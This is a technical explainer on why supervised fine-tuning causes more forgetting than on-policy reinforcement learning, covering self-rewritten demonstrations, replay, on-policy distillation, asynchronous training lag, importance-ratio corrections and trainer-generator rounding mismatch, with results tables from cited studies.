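If writing suffers more than knowledge, the style of the demonstrations might cause some of the damage. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin et al., 2026) uses a simple mathematical model to show how this could happen even when every demonstration is correct. The model answers with a single token. Half the tokens have one meaning and half have another, and the tokens in each half differ only in style. RL rewards any token with the right meaning. SFT copies a teacher that always gives a token with the right meaning but uses some of those tokens more often than others.

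Suppose the correct answer to an old question is no. The model scores each of its two tokens for no at 1.0 and each of its two tokens for yes at 0.8, and it outputs the highest-scoring token. It then trains on a new task whose teacher nearly always writes "Yes" and hardly ever "Yeah". This raises the score for "Yes" to 1.1 and lowers the score for "Yeah" to 0.5, including on the old question, because the tasks share parameters. The average score for yes is still 0.8, lower than for no, but "Yes" is now the highest-scoring token, so learning to prefer "Yes" over "Yeah" has made the model answer the old question wrong.

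Liang and colleagues split each update into a part that changes the average score of each meaning and a part that changes preferences among responses with the same meaning. For the same model and prompt, the first part points in the same direction under SFT and RL. If the model starts without a stylistic preference, the second part stays at exactly zero under RL, while SFT pushes the model towards the teacher's preference. In simulations of eight successive tasks, with sampling noise averaged out, SFT caused some forgetting at every learning rate they tried and RL caused none. When the teachers had no stylistic preference, the difference between SFT and RL disappeared.

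The effect is temporary in the theory, because SFT's errors return to zero with enough further training and small enough steps. The theory also covers only one-token answers from a linear model that starts with no stylistic preferences, while a real language model has many, and RL can reinforce them. The theory is still a hypothesis about actual chatbots, but it is useful because it suggests keeping the content of the demonstrations and changing the wording.

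### Rewriting demonstrations in the model's own words

Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, do roughly that. They start from an expert's answer and let the model rewrite it many times before any training takes place. At each step, their program cuts the current answer at a random point, shows the model the expert's solution and asks it to continue from there in its own words. It then decides whether to keep the new version $y'$ or stay with the old version $y$. The probability of keeping the new one is

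$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(y')}{p(y)} \cdot \frac{q(y)}{q(y')}\right\}.$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model assigns to an answer when it sees only the question, and $q$ is the probability that the rewriting step produces that answer given the expert's solution. If the new version is ten times as likely as the old one under $p$ and twice as likely under $q$, the ratio is 5 and the program keeps the new version. The second fraction prevents the result from favouring versions just because the rewriting step produces them often.

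This procedure, repeated long enough, yields the starting model's distribution with the incorrect answers removed, like the 80 to 20 split in the opening example. Rejection sampling (drawing answers and discarding the incorrect ones) would give the same result, but it fails on problems the model almost never solves. Starting from the expert's answer avoids that difficulty.

The table shows what happened when a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model learned chemistry or medicine. The "other tests" are an average over five benchmarks of general knowledge, science and mathematics:

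| Training | Chemistry | Other tests | Medicine | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 59.7% | 35.3% | 59.7% |
| SFT on expert answers | 61.8% | 52.0% | 44.8% | 35.3% |
| SFT on answers rewritten once | 61.3% | 55.8% | 45.7% | 51.2% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 61.8% | 56.8% | 46.6% | 50.1% |
| SFT on answers rewritten repeatedly | 66.0% | 58.6% | 45.8% | 51.6% |

For chemistry, repeated rewriting gave the best result on both measures. For medicine, rewriting once worked almost as well as rewriting repeatedly, but the model still lost at least eight points outside medicine with every method.

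A 3-billion-parameter model initially scored 31.5% on hard mathematics problems. SFT on the original solutions lowered this to 24.3%, GRPO raised it to 45.7%, and SFT on the rewritten solutions raised it to 49.5% and caused no more forgetting than GRPO. The researchers tuned SFT but ran GRPO with another paper's default settings, so the comparison with RL may favor their method. Running GRPO after SFT on the rewritten solutions gave the best score, 54.5%.

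These datasets stay fixed during training, yet SFT on them is competitive with methods that sample throughout. This supports the finding in *RL's Razor* that well-chosen fixed labels can beat RL. The result doesn't extend to ordinary demonstrations, because the rewritten answers suit only the model that wrote them. Qwen did very badly when trained on answers rewritten for Olmo, another open model. Rewriting also takes a lot of sampling. At the settings in the paper, rewriting one answer of the maximum length, 1,856 tokens, means generating more than 150,000 tokens, although a developer only has to do this once.

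### InstructGPT's losses on public benchmarks

PPO can cause forgetting too. With PPO alone, InstructGPT fell behind GPT-3 on the reading tests SQuAD and DROP and on other tests, such as French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax. If the simplest version of the on-policy argument were right, the policy should have kept these abilities, because it trained entirely on its own responses, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point.

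Ouyang and colleagues tested a larger penalty on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising $\beta$ from 0.02 to 2. The scores on SQuAD and DROP still did not fully recover, and the policy earned much less reward. One possible reason is that the penalty applied only to responses to customers' prompts, so it did nothing directly to preserve the model's behaviour on a reading passage followed by a question. The result fits poorly with the idea that distance on the new task determines forgetting, although the experiments behind that idea used right-or-wrong rewards, while InstructGPT's came from a learned model of people's preferences.

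Mixing pretraining text into the updates worked better. It reduced the drops in performance on all the affected benchmarks and took the model past GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. The most effective protection against forgetting in this on-policy method was therefore fixed text that the policy had not written.

### Replaying old tasks

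Replay means reusing old data while learning something new, and the answers in that data can be the original ones or the model's own. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models on eight tasks in a row, including summarising meetings, completing Python code and simplifying German news. Ordinary replay mixes a few of the old tasks' original answers into the data for the next task. In on-policy replay, the current model answers some of the old prompts again, a program scores its answers, and the best ones go into the mix. Training is otherwise plain SFT.

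They measured forgetting as backward transfer, the average change in accuracy on each earlier task between the end of its own training and the end of the whole sequence. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model:

| Old answers in the mix | Size of the replay set | Backward transfer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −13.93 | 55.02% |
| Original answers | 1% | −4.27 | 62.57% |
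| The model's best answers | 1% | −2.29 | 65.45% |
| Original answers | 10% | −1.37 | 66.08% |
| The model's best answers | 10% | −0.65 | 65.92% |
| The model's worst answers | 10% | −3.47 | 65.01% |

Replay of any kind accounts for most of the improvement from −13.93 to −0.65. At the 10% budget, the original answers reduced the loss to 1.37 points and left the model with slightly higher final accuracy. The model's own answers had a clearer advantage when the budget was smaller. On a Llama 3.1 model, which forgot even more without replay, a 1% budget improved backward transfer from −17.07 to −2.89 with the model's own best answers and to −5.36 with the original answers.

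In the last row, replaying the model's own worst answers protected old abilities less well than replaying the original answers. Training on the model's own samples therefore also requires some way to pick out good ones, though this need not be an external reward. Chen, Zhu and colleagues also selected answers by the average log-probability the model gave their tokens. At a 1% budget, this produced a backward transfer of −2.08 and a final accuracy of 65.11%, almost the same as with the scoring program. It did worse on one set of arithmetic problems, where the model was confident in wrong answers.

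A model's own samples can even do harm when nothing selects among them. Thinking Machines Lab sampled responses from Qwen3-32B and ran SFT on the same model with all of them (*On-Policy Distillation*, 2025). On average, such data should have no effect at first, because the expected gradient of the log-probability over a model's own samples is zero, but every useful learning rate made the model worse at following instructions. The company's explanation is that any finite batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so the first update changes the model a little, after which the dataset is slightly off-policy and nothing in the training corrects the change.

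### On-policy distillation

A teacher can supply that pull. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a response and a teacher model computes how likely it would have been to choose each of the student's tokens. The advantage of each token is

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.3 and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the advantage is 0.47. The student gets a signal for every token instead of one score for the whole response, and the lab could reuse its RL code.

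In one example, a student model had to work out how many whole ice cubes would be left in a hot frying pan, and treated the question as pure arithmetic. The teacher gave low probabilities to the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. It barely penalised the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the earlier tokens. A reward based only on the final answer would have penalised every token equally.

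Thinking Machines Lab used the method to repair forgetting. It wanted an assistant that knew the company's internal documents, so it trained Qwen3-8B on them, and the model became much worse at following instructions. Adding chat data that Qwen3-8B had written itself limited the damage. Then the company used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher for on-policy distillation on general chat prompts, which had nothing to do with the documents:

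| Model | Questions about the documents | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered most of the lost ability, and the model also answered questions about the documents better than before. The new knowledge had to come from fixed text because the model could not learn the contents of unseen documents by sampling its own responses. The experiment did not test SFT on the original model's responses after the document training, so it shows that on-policy distillation can restore a lost skill, but not that it does so better than SFT.

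On-policy distillation needs much less compute than RL if a good teacher already exists. The Qwen3 Technical Report describes a small model that solved 55.0% of the 2024 AIME problems after SFT. RL raised this to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. In its own version of the experiment, Thinking Machines Lab used on-policy distillation to raise a model's score from 60% to 70% in about 150 updates, and estimated that further SFT would have needed 9 to 30 times as much compute. That estimate extrapolates a trend from 400,000 prompts to 2 million, so it is less certain than the comparison with RL. In Xie and colleagues' agent tasks, by contrast, SFT needed far less compute. None of these figures includes the compute used to train the teacher.

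When no stronger teacher exists, self-distillation uses the model as its own teacher, with a worked solution in the teacher's prompt. This can backfire in models that reason at length. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* reports that it reduced the accuracy of such models on mathematics competitions by up to 17% of its original value, across five Qwen3 and OLMo models. Accuracy fell further when the teacher saw more of the solution. A teacher that already has the solution has little need to check its work, and the training penalised students for correcting themselves. In the replay experiments, self-distillation caused the least forgetting at a 1% budget, with a backward transfer of −1.00, but only because the model had learned less. The Qwen 2.5 model scored 28 on meeting summaries, compared with 60 for ordinary replay.

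### Combining specialists in 2026 models

On-policy distillation has moved quickly from experiments into the training of large models. Qwen3's developers used it in 2025 to transfer abilities from large models to small ones. In 2026, Xiaomi and Zhipu also reported substantial gains from it in MiMo and GLM-5, but they used it mainly to keep several abilities together in one model.

Forgetting is a larger problem for developers who want one model to be good at mathematics, programming, agent work and conversation. Training the model on these in turn can make it lose earlier skills, even when every stage uses RL. MiMo's developers instead trained a specialist for each field, then had a single student model answer prompts from all the fields while the relevant specialist graded its tokens. GLM-5 went through successive RL stages, and its developers used earlier versions of the model as teachers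 to restore skills that later stages had weakened. They would not have needed this step if on-policy training prevented forgetting by itself.

The developers' reports describe complete training recipes, so they don't isolate the effect of the student's own samples. In a more controlled comparison, Xie and colleagues found that the 1.7-billion-parameter student kept more of its other abilities after on-policy distillation than after SFT.

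## How current the policy that generates the samples must be

Unlike training on a fixed dataset, on-policy training requires the model to keep generating new text throughout training. Developers can reduce the computation this takes by using text from a slightly older version of the model, but there is a limit to how old that version can be.

### What fresh responses cost

A language model can process a finished text much faster than it can write one of the same length. It computes the probabilities of all the tokens in a demonstration in a single pass through the network. When it writes, each token depends on the ones before it, so a response of 30,000 tokens takes 30,000 passes, one after another.

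In synchronous training, generation and updates take turns, so the trainer cannot start until the longest response in a batch is complete. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* describes this barrier in a review of open-source RL libraries. Suppose a machine writes four responses at once, each at 100 tokens per second. Three have 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, and the fourth has 30,000. The first three finish within 30 seconds, but the batch takes 300, so the machine uses only 30% of its capacity. Developers can put generation and training on the same GPUs, where only one runs at a time, or on separate GPUs, where each group waits for the other.

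These delays matter more now that RL takes up so much of the computing. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reports that Reflection AI trained Beam, an open model with 501 billion parameters, on more than 100 million rollouts. The run took four weeks on 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs. InstructGPT's policy wrote about one four-hundredth as many responses. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) credits part of that model's improvement to "a large, unified RL run", and its RL tasks included hundreds of thousands of long coding problems. In a December 2026 lecture, Lambert compares the GPU-hours that three models needed:

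| Model | Released | Pretraining | RL | RL relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | About 5% |
| Beam | October 2026 | Under 4.1 million | About 7.1 million | More than 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 2026 | About 0.11 million | About 0.44 million | About 4 times |

The last row is the least certain because Thinking Machines published the length of the pretraining run but not the number of GPUs, which Lambert had to estimate. GPU-hours include time when chips are partly idle, as they are during sampling. Much of RL's running time is sampling, so its share of the arithmetic is smaller than its share of GPU-hours.

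The same lecture cites figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, some of them estimates, for the combined compute of OpenAI and Anthropic. Pretraining's share falls from 67% in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while the share for post-training and RL rises from 5% to 55%. In China, MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (2026) describes RL at a scale of 3 trillion parameters and 10,000 accelerators.

### Generating text while the policy changes

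Asynchronous training removes most of the waiting. One group of GPUs generates responses continuously while another group, the learner, updates the policy. Suppose the learner sends its latest policy, version 10, to the generators, which start a new response and record the probability of each token. Meanwhile, the learner trains on responses that finished earlier and produces versions 11, 12 and 13. The new response then finishes, receives its score and joins a queue. By the time the learner uses it, the policy has reached version 14. A response generated by version $v$ and used by the learner at version $k$ has a policy lag of $k - v$, which is 4 here.

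In the example with four responses, the machine could now start another response as soon as one finished. Responses average 9,000 tokens, which take 90 seconds to write, so the machine would produce about 13 in 300 seconds instead of four. *Stable Asynchrony* reports that asynchronous training is typically two to three times as fast as synchronous training and is standard for most large post-training runs.

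A long response may still be unfinished when new weights arrive. Some systems finish it with the old weights. Others load the new weights immediately, so the first half of a response can come from version 10 and the second half from version 12. The learner can still correct for the difference, because the system records each token's probability under the version that sampled it.

### Reweighting an old batch

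PPO's samples already come from a slightly older policy, up to seven updates behind in InstructGPT, and PPO handles this lag with the importance ratio and the clip. The earlier example of a policy with three possible answers shows why this may not work for much older data. Answers A, B and C score 0, 1 and 3. Their probabilities were 70%, 25% and 5% at the start and 29%, 29% and 42% after two rounds of updates.

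Suppose a batch of 512 answers sampled at the start reaches the learner only after those two rounds, with advantages based on the original average score of 0.40. About 26 of the answers are C. C is now 8.4 times as likely as it was, so each C answer should be weighted by 8.4. Together they then count as about 216 answers, which is about how many C answers a fresh batch would contain.

The table gives the average gradient for each answer's adjustable number, depending on how the learner treats the old batch:

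| Treatment of the old batch | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.28 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Exact ratios | −0.45 | −0.16 | 0.61 |
| Ratios capped at 2 | −0.21 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| PPO's clip, with limits of 0.8 and 1.2 | −0.05 | 0.12 | −0.07 |

Only the exact ratios give the same result as a fresh batch. They lower the probability of B, which now scores below average, while the other treatments still raise it. PPO's clip does worst because A has already become much less likely and C much more likely, so the clip removes the gradient from both. Only the samples of B still count, and their advantage is positive but outdated, so training makes B more likely and C, the best answer, less likely. The example exaggerates the problem, since real updates change a policy far less than these two rounds did, but the clip was designed for small changes and can push the policy in the wrong direction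 after large ones.

Exact ratios get the average right but make it noisier, because C's large gradient now depends on only 26 answers. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of answer $i$. It would be 512 if all the weights were equal. Here it is about 128, so the old batch is worth roughly a quarter as many fresh answers. The method in *Stable Asynchrony* uses the effective sample size to take smaller steps when a few responses dominate a batch.

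### Ratios for long responses

The exact ratio for a whole response is the product of its tokens' ratios. If every token has become 1% more likely, a 1,000-token response has a ratio of $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. If every token has become 1% less likely, the ratio is about 0.00004. One response could therefore outweigh the rest of the batch even though the two policies barely differ at any single token.

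Developers therefore usually correct each token separately, as PPO does, although this gets less accurate as the policy moves away from the version that generated the text. Truncated importance sampling also caps the token ratios. A token above the cap still contributes a gradient, but with limited weight, whereas PPO's clip removes the gradient. The cap prevents a few tokens from dominating an update, but it biases the update against the tokens whose probability has risen most. In the three-answer example, a cap of 2 makes the 26 samples of C count as 52 answers instead of 216.

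A learner can also reject data whose ratio or lag exceeds some limit. This avoids the worst errors but wastes text that took a lot of compute to generate. A limit on lag also tends to remove long responses, since they take the longest to generate. If the hardest problems need the longest responses, the policy gets less training on those problems.

### Different probabilities from the same weights

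Even synchronous training is usually not exactly on-policy. Developers generate text with one program, such as vLLM, which is designed to produce tokens quickly, and train with another, which is designed to process whole texts and compute gradients. Even with identical weights and text, the two programs can give slightly different probabilities for the same token.

The cause is rounding. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch*, illustrate it with bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. The next number after 2 in this format is 2.015625. Adding half of that gap, 0.0078125, to 2 gives a result that rounds back to 2, and adding it again gives the same result. If the program adds the two small numbers together first and then adds their sum to 2, the total is 2.015625. A language model performs a huge number of additions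 to compute each probability, and the two programs group them differently.

The resulting differences are small for a single token. vLLM's *Announcing vime* (2026), which introduces an RL framework, reports an average difference of about 0.028 in log-probability, or about 3% of a token's probability, and describes this as good agreement. If such differences were independent and followed a bell curve centered on zero, most would cancel out. Even so, the ratio for a 1,000-token response would typically be off by a factor of about 3, and for a 32,000-token response by a factor of about 500.

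In 2025, Yao, Liu and colleagues pointed out that this gap turns supposedly on-policy training into off-policy training, and used truncated importance sampling to correct it. Developers have since added their correction to at least five open-source RL libraries. In asynchronous training, the ratio can account for both the software gap and the lag. Suppose the generator recorded a probability of 0.20 for a token, while the trainer computes 0.21 with the same weights and 0.25 after several updates. The full ratio is 0.25/0.20 = 1.25, which is the product of 1.05 from the software gap and about 1.19 from the updates.

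*Defeating the trainer-generator* traces failed training runs to an interaction between PPO's clip and bfloat16 rounding noise. If the ratio compares the trainer's probability for a token with the generator's, this noise can push the ratio past a clipping limit before the policy has changed, and the token then loses its gradient.

vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) relates a case from the company Fireworks, which trained the model GLM-5.2. Clipping discarded about 45% of the tokens, and the reward collapsed around step 20. A second run, with identical arithmetic in both programs, lost no tokens to clipping and remained stable. vLLM also cites VeXact, a ByteDance study in which the mismatch alone could destabilise REINFORCE and GRPO. It could distort the updates before the measured KL divergence reacted, so a developer who watched only that number might notice too late.

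### Matching the arithmetic or correcting for it

Zhang and colleagues at Google removed the mismatch between the generator's and the trainer's log-probabilities on the company's TPU chips. They fixed the order of additions within each chip and between chips, and made both programs compute the final log-probabilities the same way. The trainer also reused the generator's calculations, with separate rules for computing gradients. On 64 chips, the two programs' log-probabilities then matched to the last bit.

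To find where disagreements arose, they compared three calculations of each token's log-probability: the generator's as it wrote, the generator's when it reprocessed the finished text, and the trainer's. A difference between the first two points to the generation software, and a difference between the last two points to the boundary between the generator and the trainer. Exact agreement shows that synchronous training can be truly on-policy on a large system. It doesn't show how much the trained model gains, for which the two GLM-5.2 runs are better evidence. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes an earlier run with matching arithmetic on a much smaller model, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3.

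Matching the arithmetic can slow down generation, so Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, calls complete elimination of the mismatch impractical. The following month, however, engineers got exact agreement on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and lost only 8.7% of generation speed, according to Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026) in *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL*. That loss is small compared with the gain from asynchronous training. But developers who speed up generation with quantisation, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision, introduce a mismatch deliberately and may prefer to correct for it rather than eliminate it.

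Ryabinin attributes most of the instability to drift, a persistent bias between the two programs that accumulates with every update. Suppose the trainer gives two equally good tokens a probability of 50% each, but the generator gives the first one 51%. If both have an advantage of 1, training should favour neither. But the first appears slightly more often, so the average gradient for its adjustable number is $0.51 \times 0.5 - 0.49 \times 0.5 = 0.01$ instead of zero. As long as the generator's bias persists, each update raises that number a little more on average.

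Score centering adds a term to the update that cancels the drift. Ryabinin tested it on models with 0.6 billion to 30 billion parameters. With quantised generation, it worked as well as or better than importance sampling, and its advantage grew with the mismatch. With outdated samples, combining the two worked better than importance sampling alone.

### How much lag training tolerates

Shen and colleagues at Nvidia and the startup Inferact took the opposite approach in REINFORCE Zero, a version of REINFORCE for asynchronous training. They first matched the two programs' arithmetic, then used token ratios without capping them or rejecting any samples. They report that the method trained stably for 20,000 updates. It ran with lags of 2 and 8 on mathematical reasoning and still learned with a lag of 64 on tasks that involved software tools.

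They argue that lag changes the probabilities smoothly, so the ratios can correct for it, whereas the software mismatch fluctuates and the ratios don't remove it. If they are right, rounding caused some of the instability that developers have blamed on old samples.

REINFORCE Zero completed training steps 2.40 times as fast as synchronous training with matched arithmetic. That figure measures throughput, not learning, so if each step on older data improved the policy only 80% as much, the real speedup would be 1.9 times. *Stable Asynchrony* reports a result that is easier to interpret. On a long task with tool use, its method reached the same performance as synchronous training 2.5 times as fast. The lag in that comparison was only two updates, so developers may get most of the speedup without using very old samples.

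The same paper reports stable training on mathematics and general reasoning with samples up to 128 steps old. Existing methods, such as clipping and masking, had worked at low lag, but none was robust at high lag. The paper's method limits the noise from uneven weights, while REINFORCE Zero leaves the weights unchanged and removes the software mismatch. Both may sometimes be necessary, because matching the arithmetic does not correct for changes in the policy itself. Ryabinin's results also suggest that ratios alone are not always the best correction for old samples.

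The policy can also change by very different amounts over a lag of 64 updates, depending on the run. If each update raises the log-probability of a response by 0.02, the response becomes 3.6 times as likely after 64 updates, compared with about 360,000 times as likely if each update raises it by 0.2. A developer who doubles the learning rate may therefore have to reduce the lag, even if the old limit worked well.

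Most of these tests involved mathematics or tool use, and the acceptable delay may be shorter with a learned reward model. In experiments by Tajwar and colleagues, a lag of up to three updates was enough to slow learning when the best responses were far from the policy's usual ones, but in experiments by Tang and colleagues, mild shuffling did no harm. Generating new answers once per epoch gave much of the benefit for keeping old abilities. The acceptable age of a sample therefore depends on the developer's goal and on how fast the policy is changing.

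### Old rollouts and human demonstrations

Some older RL methods store their experience in a replay buffer and reuse it. They can do this because they estimate the value of an action, which doesn't depend on which policy chose it. PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE instead use recently generated samples, as Lambert notes in the RLHF Book. The asynchronous results show that these samples can be dozens of updates old, but this tolerance does not extend to demonstrations written by humans.

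Unlike a human answer, a rollout from 64 updates ago has recorded token probabilities from the policy that generated it, so the learner can reweight it, or discard it if that policy differs too much from the current one.

In an asynchronous run, the samples also keep up with the policy, but with a delay. InstructGPT's PPO stage made 4,000 updates. If its samples had lagged by a constant 64 updates, the last update would have used text from the policy after about 3,936 updates. A fixed set of responses from the starting model would have been 4,000 updates old by then. The learner could still have computed the ratios from the recorded probabilities, but the set would have contained few examples of anything the policy had since learned to write.
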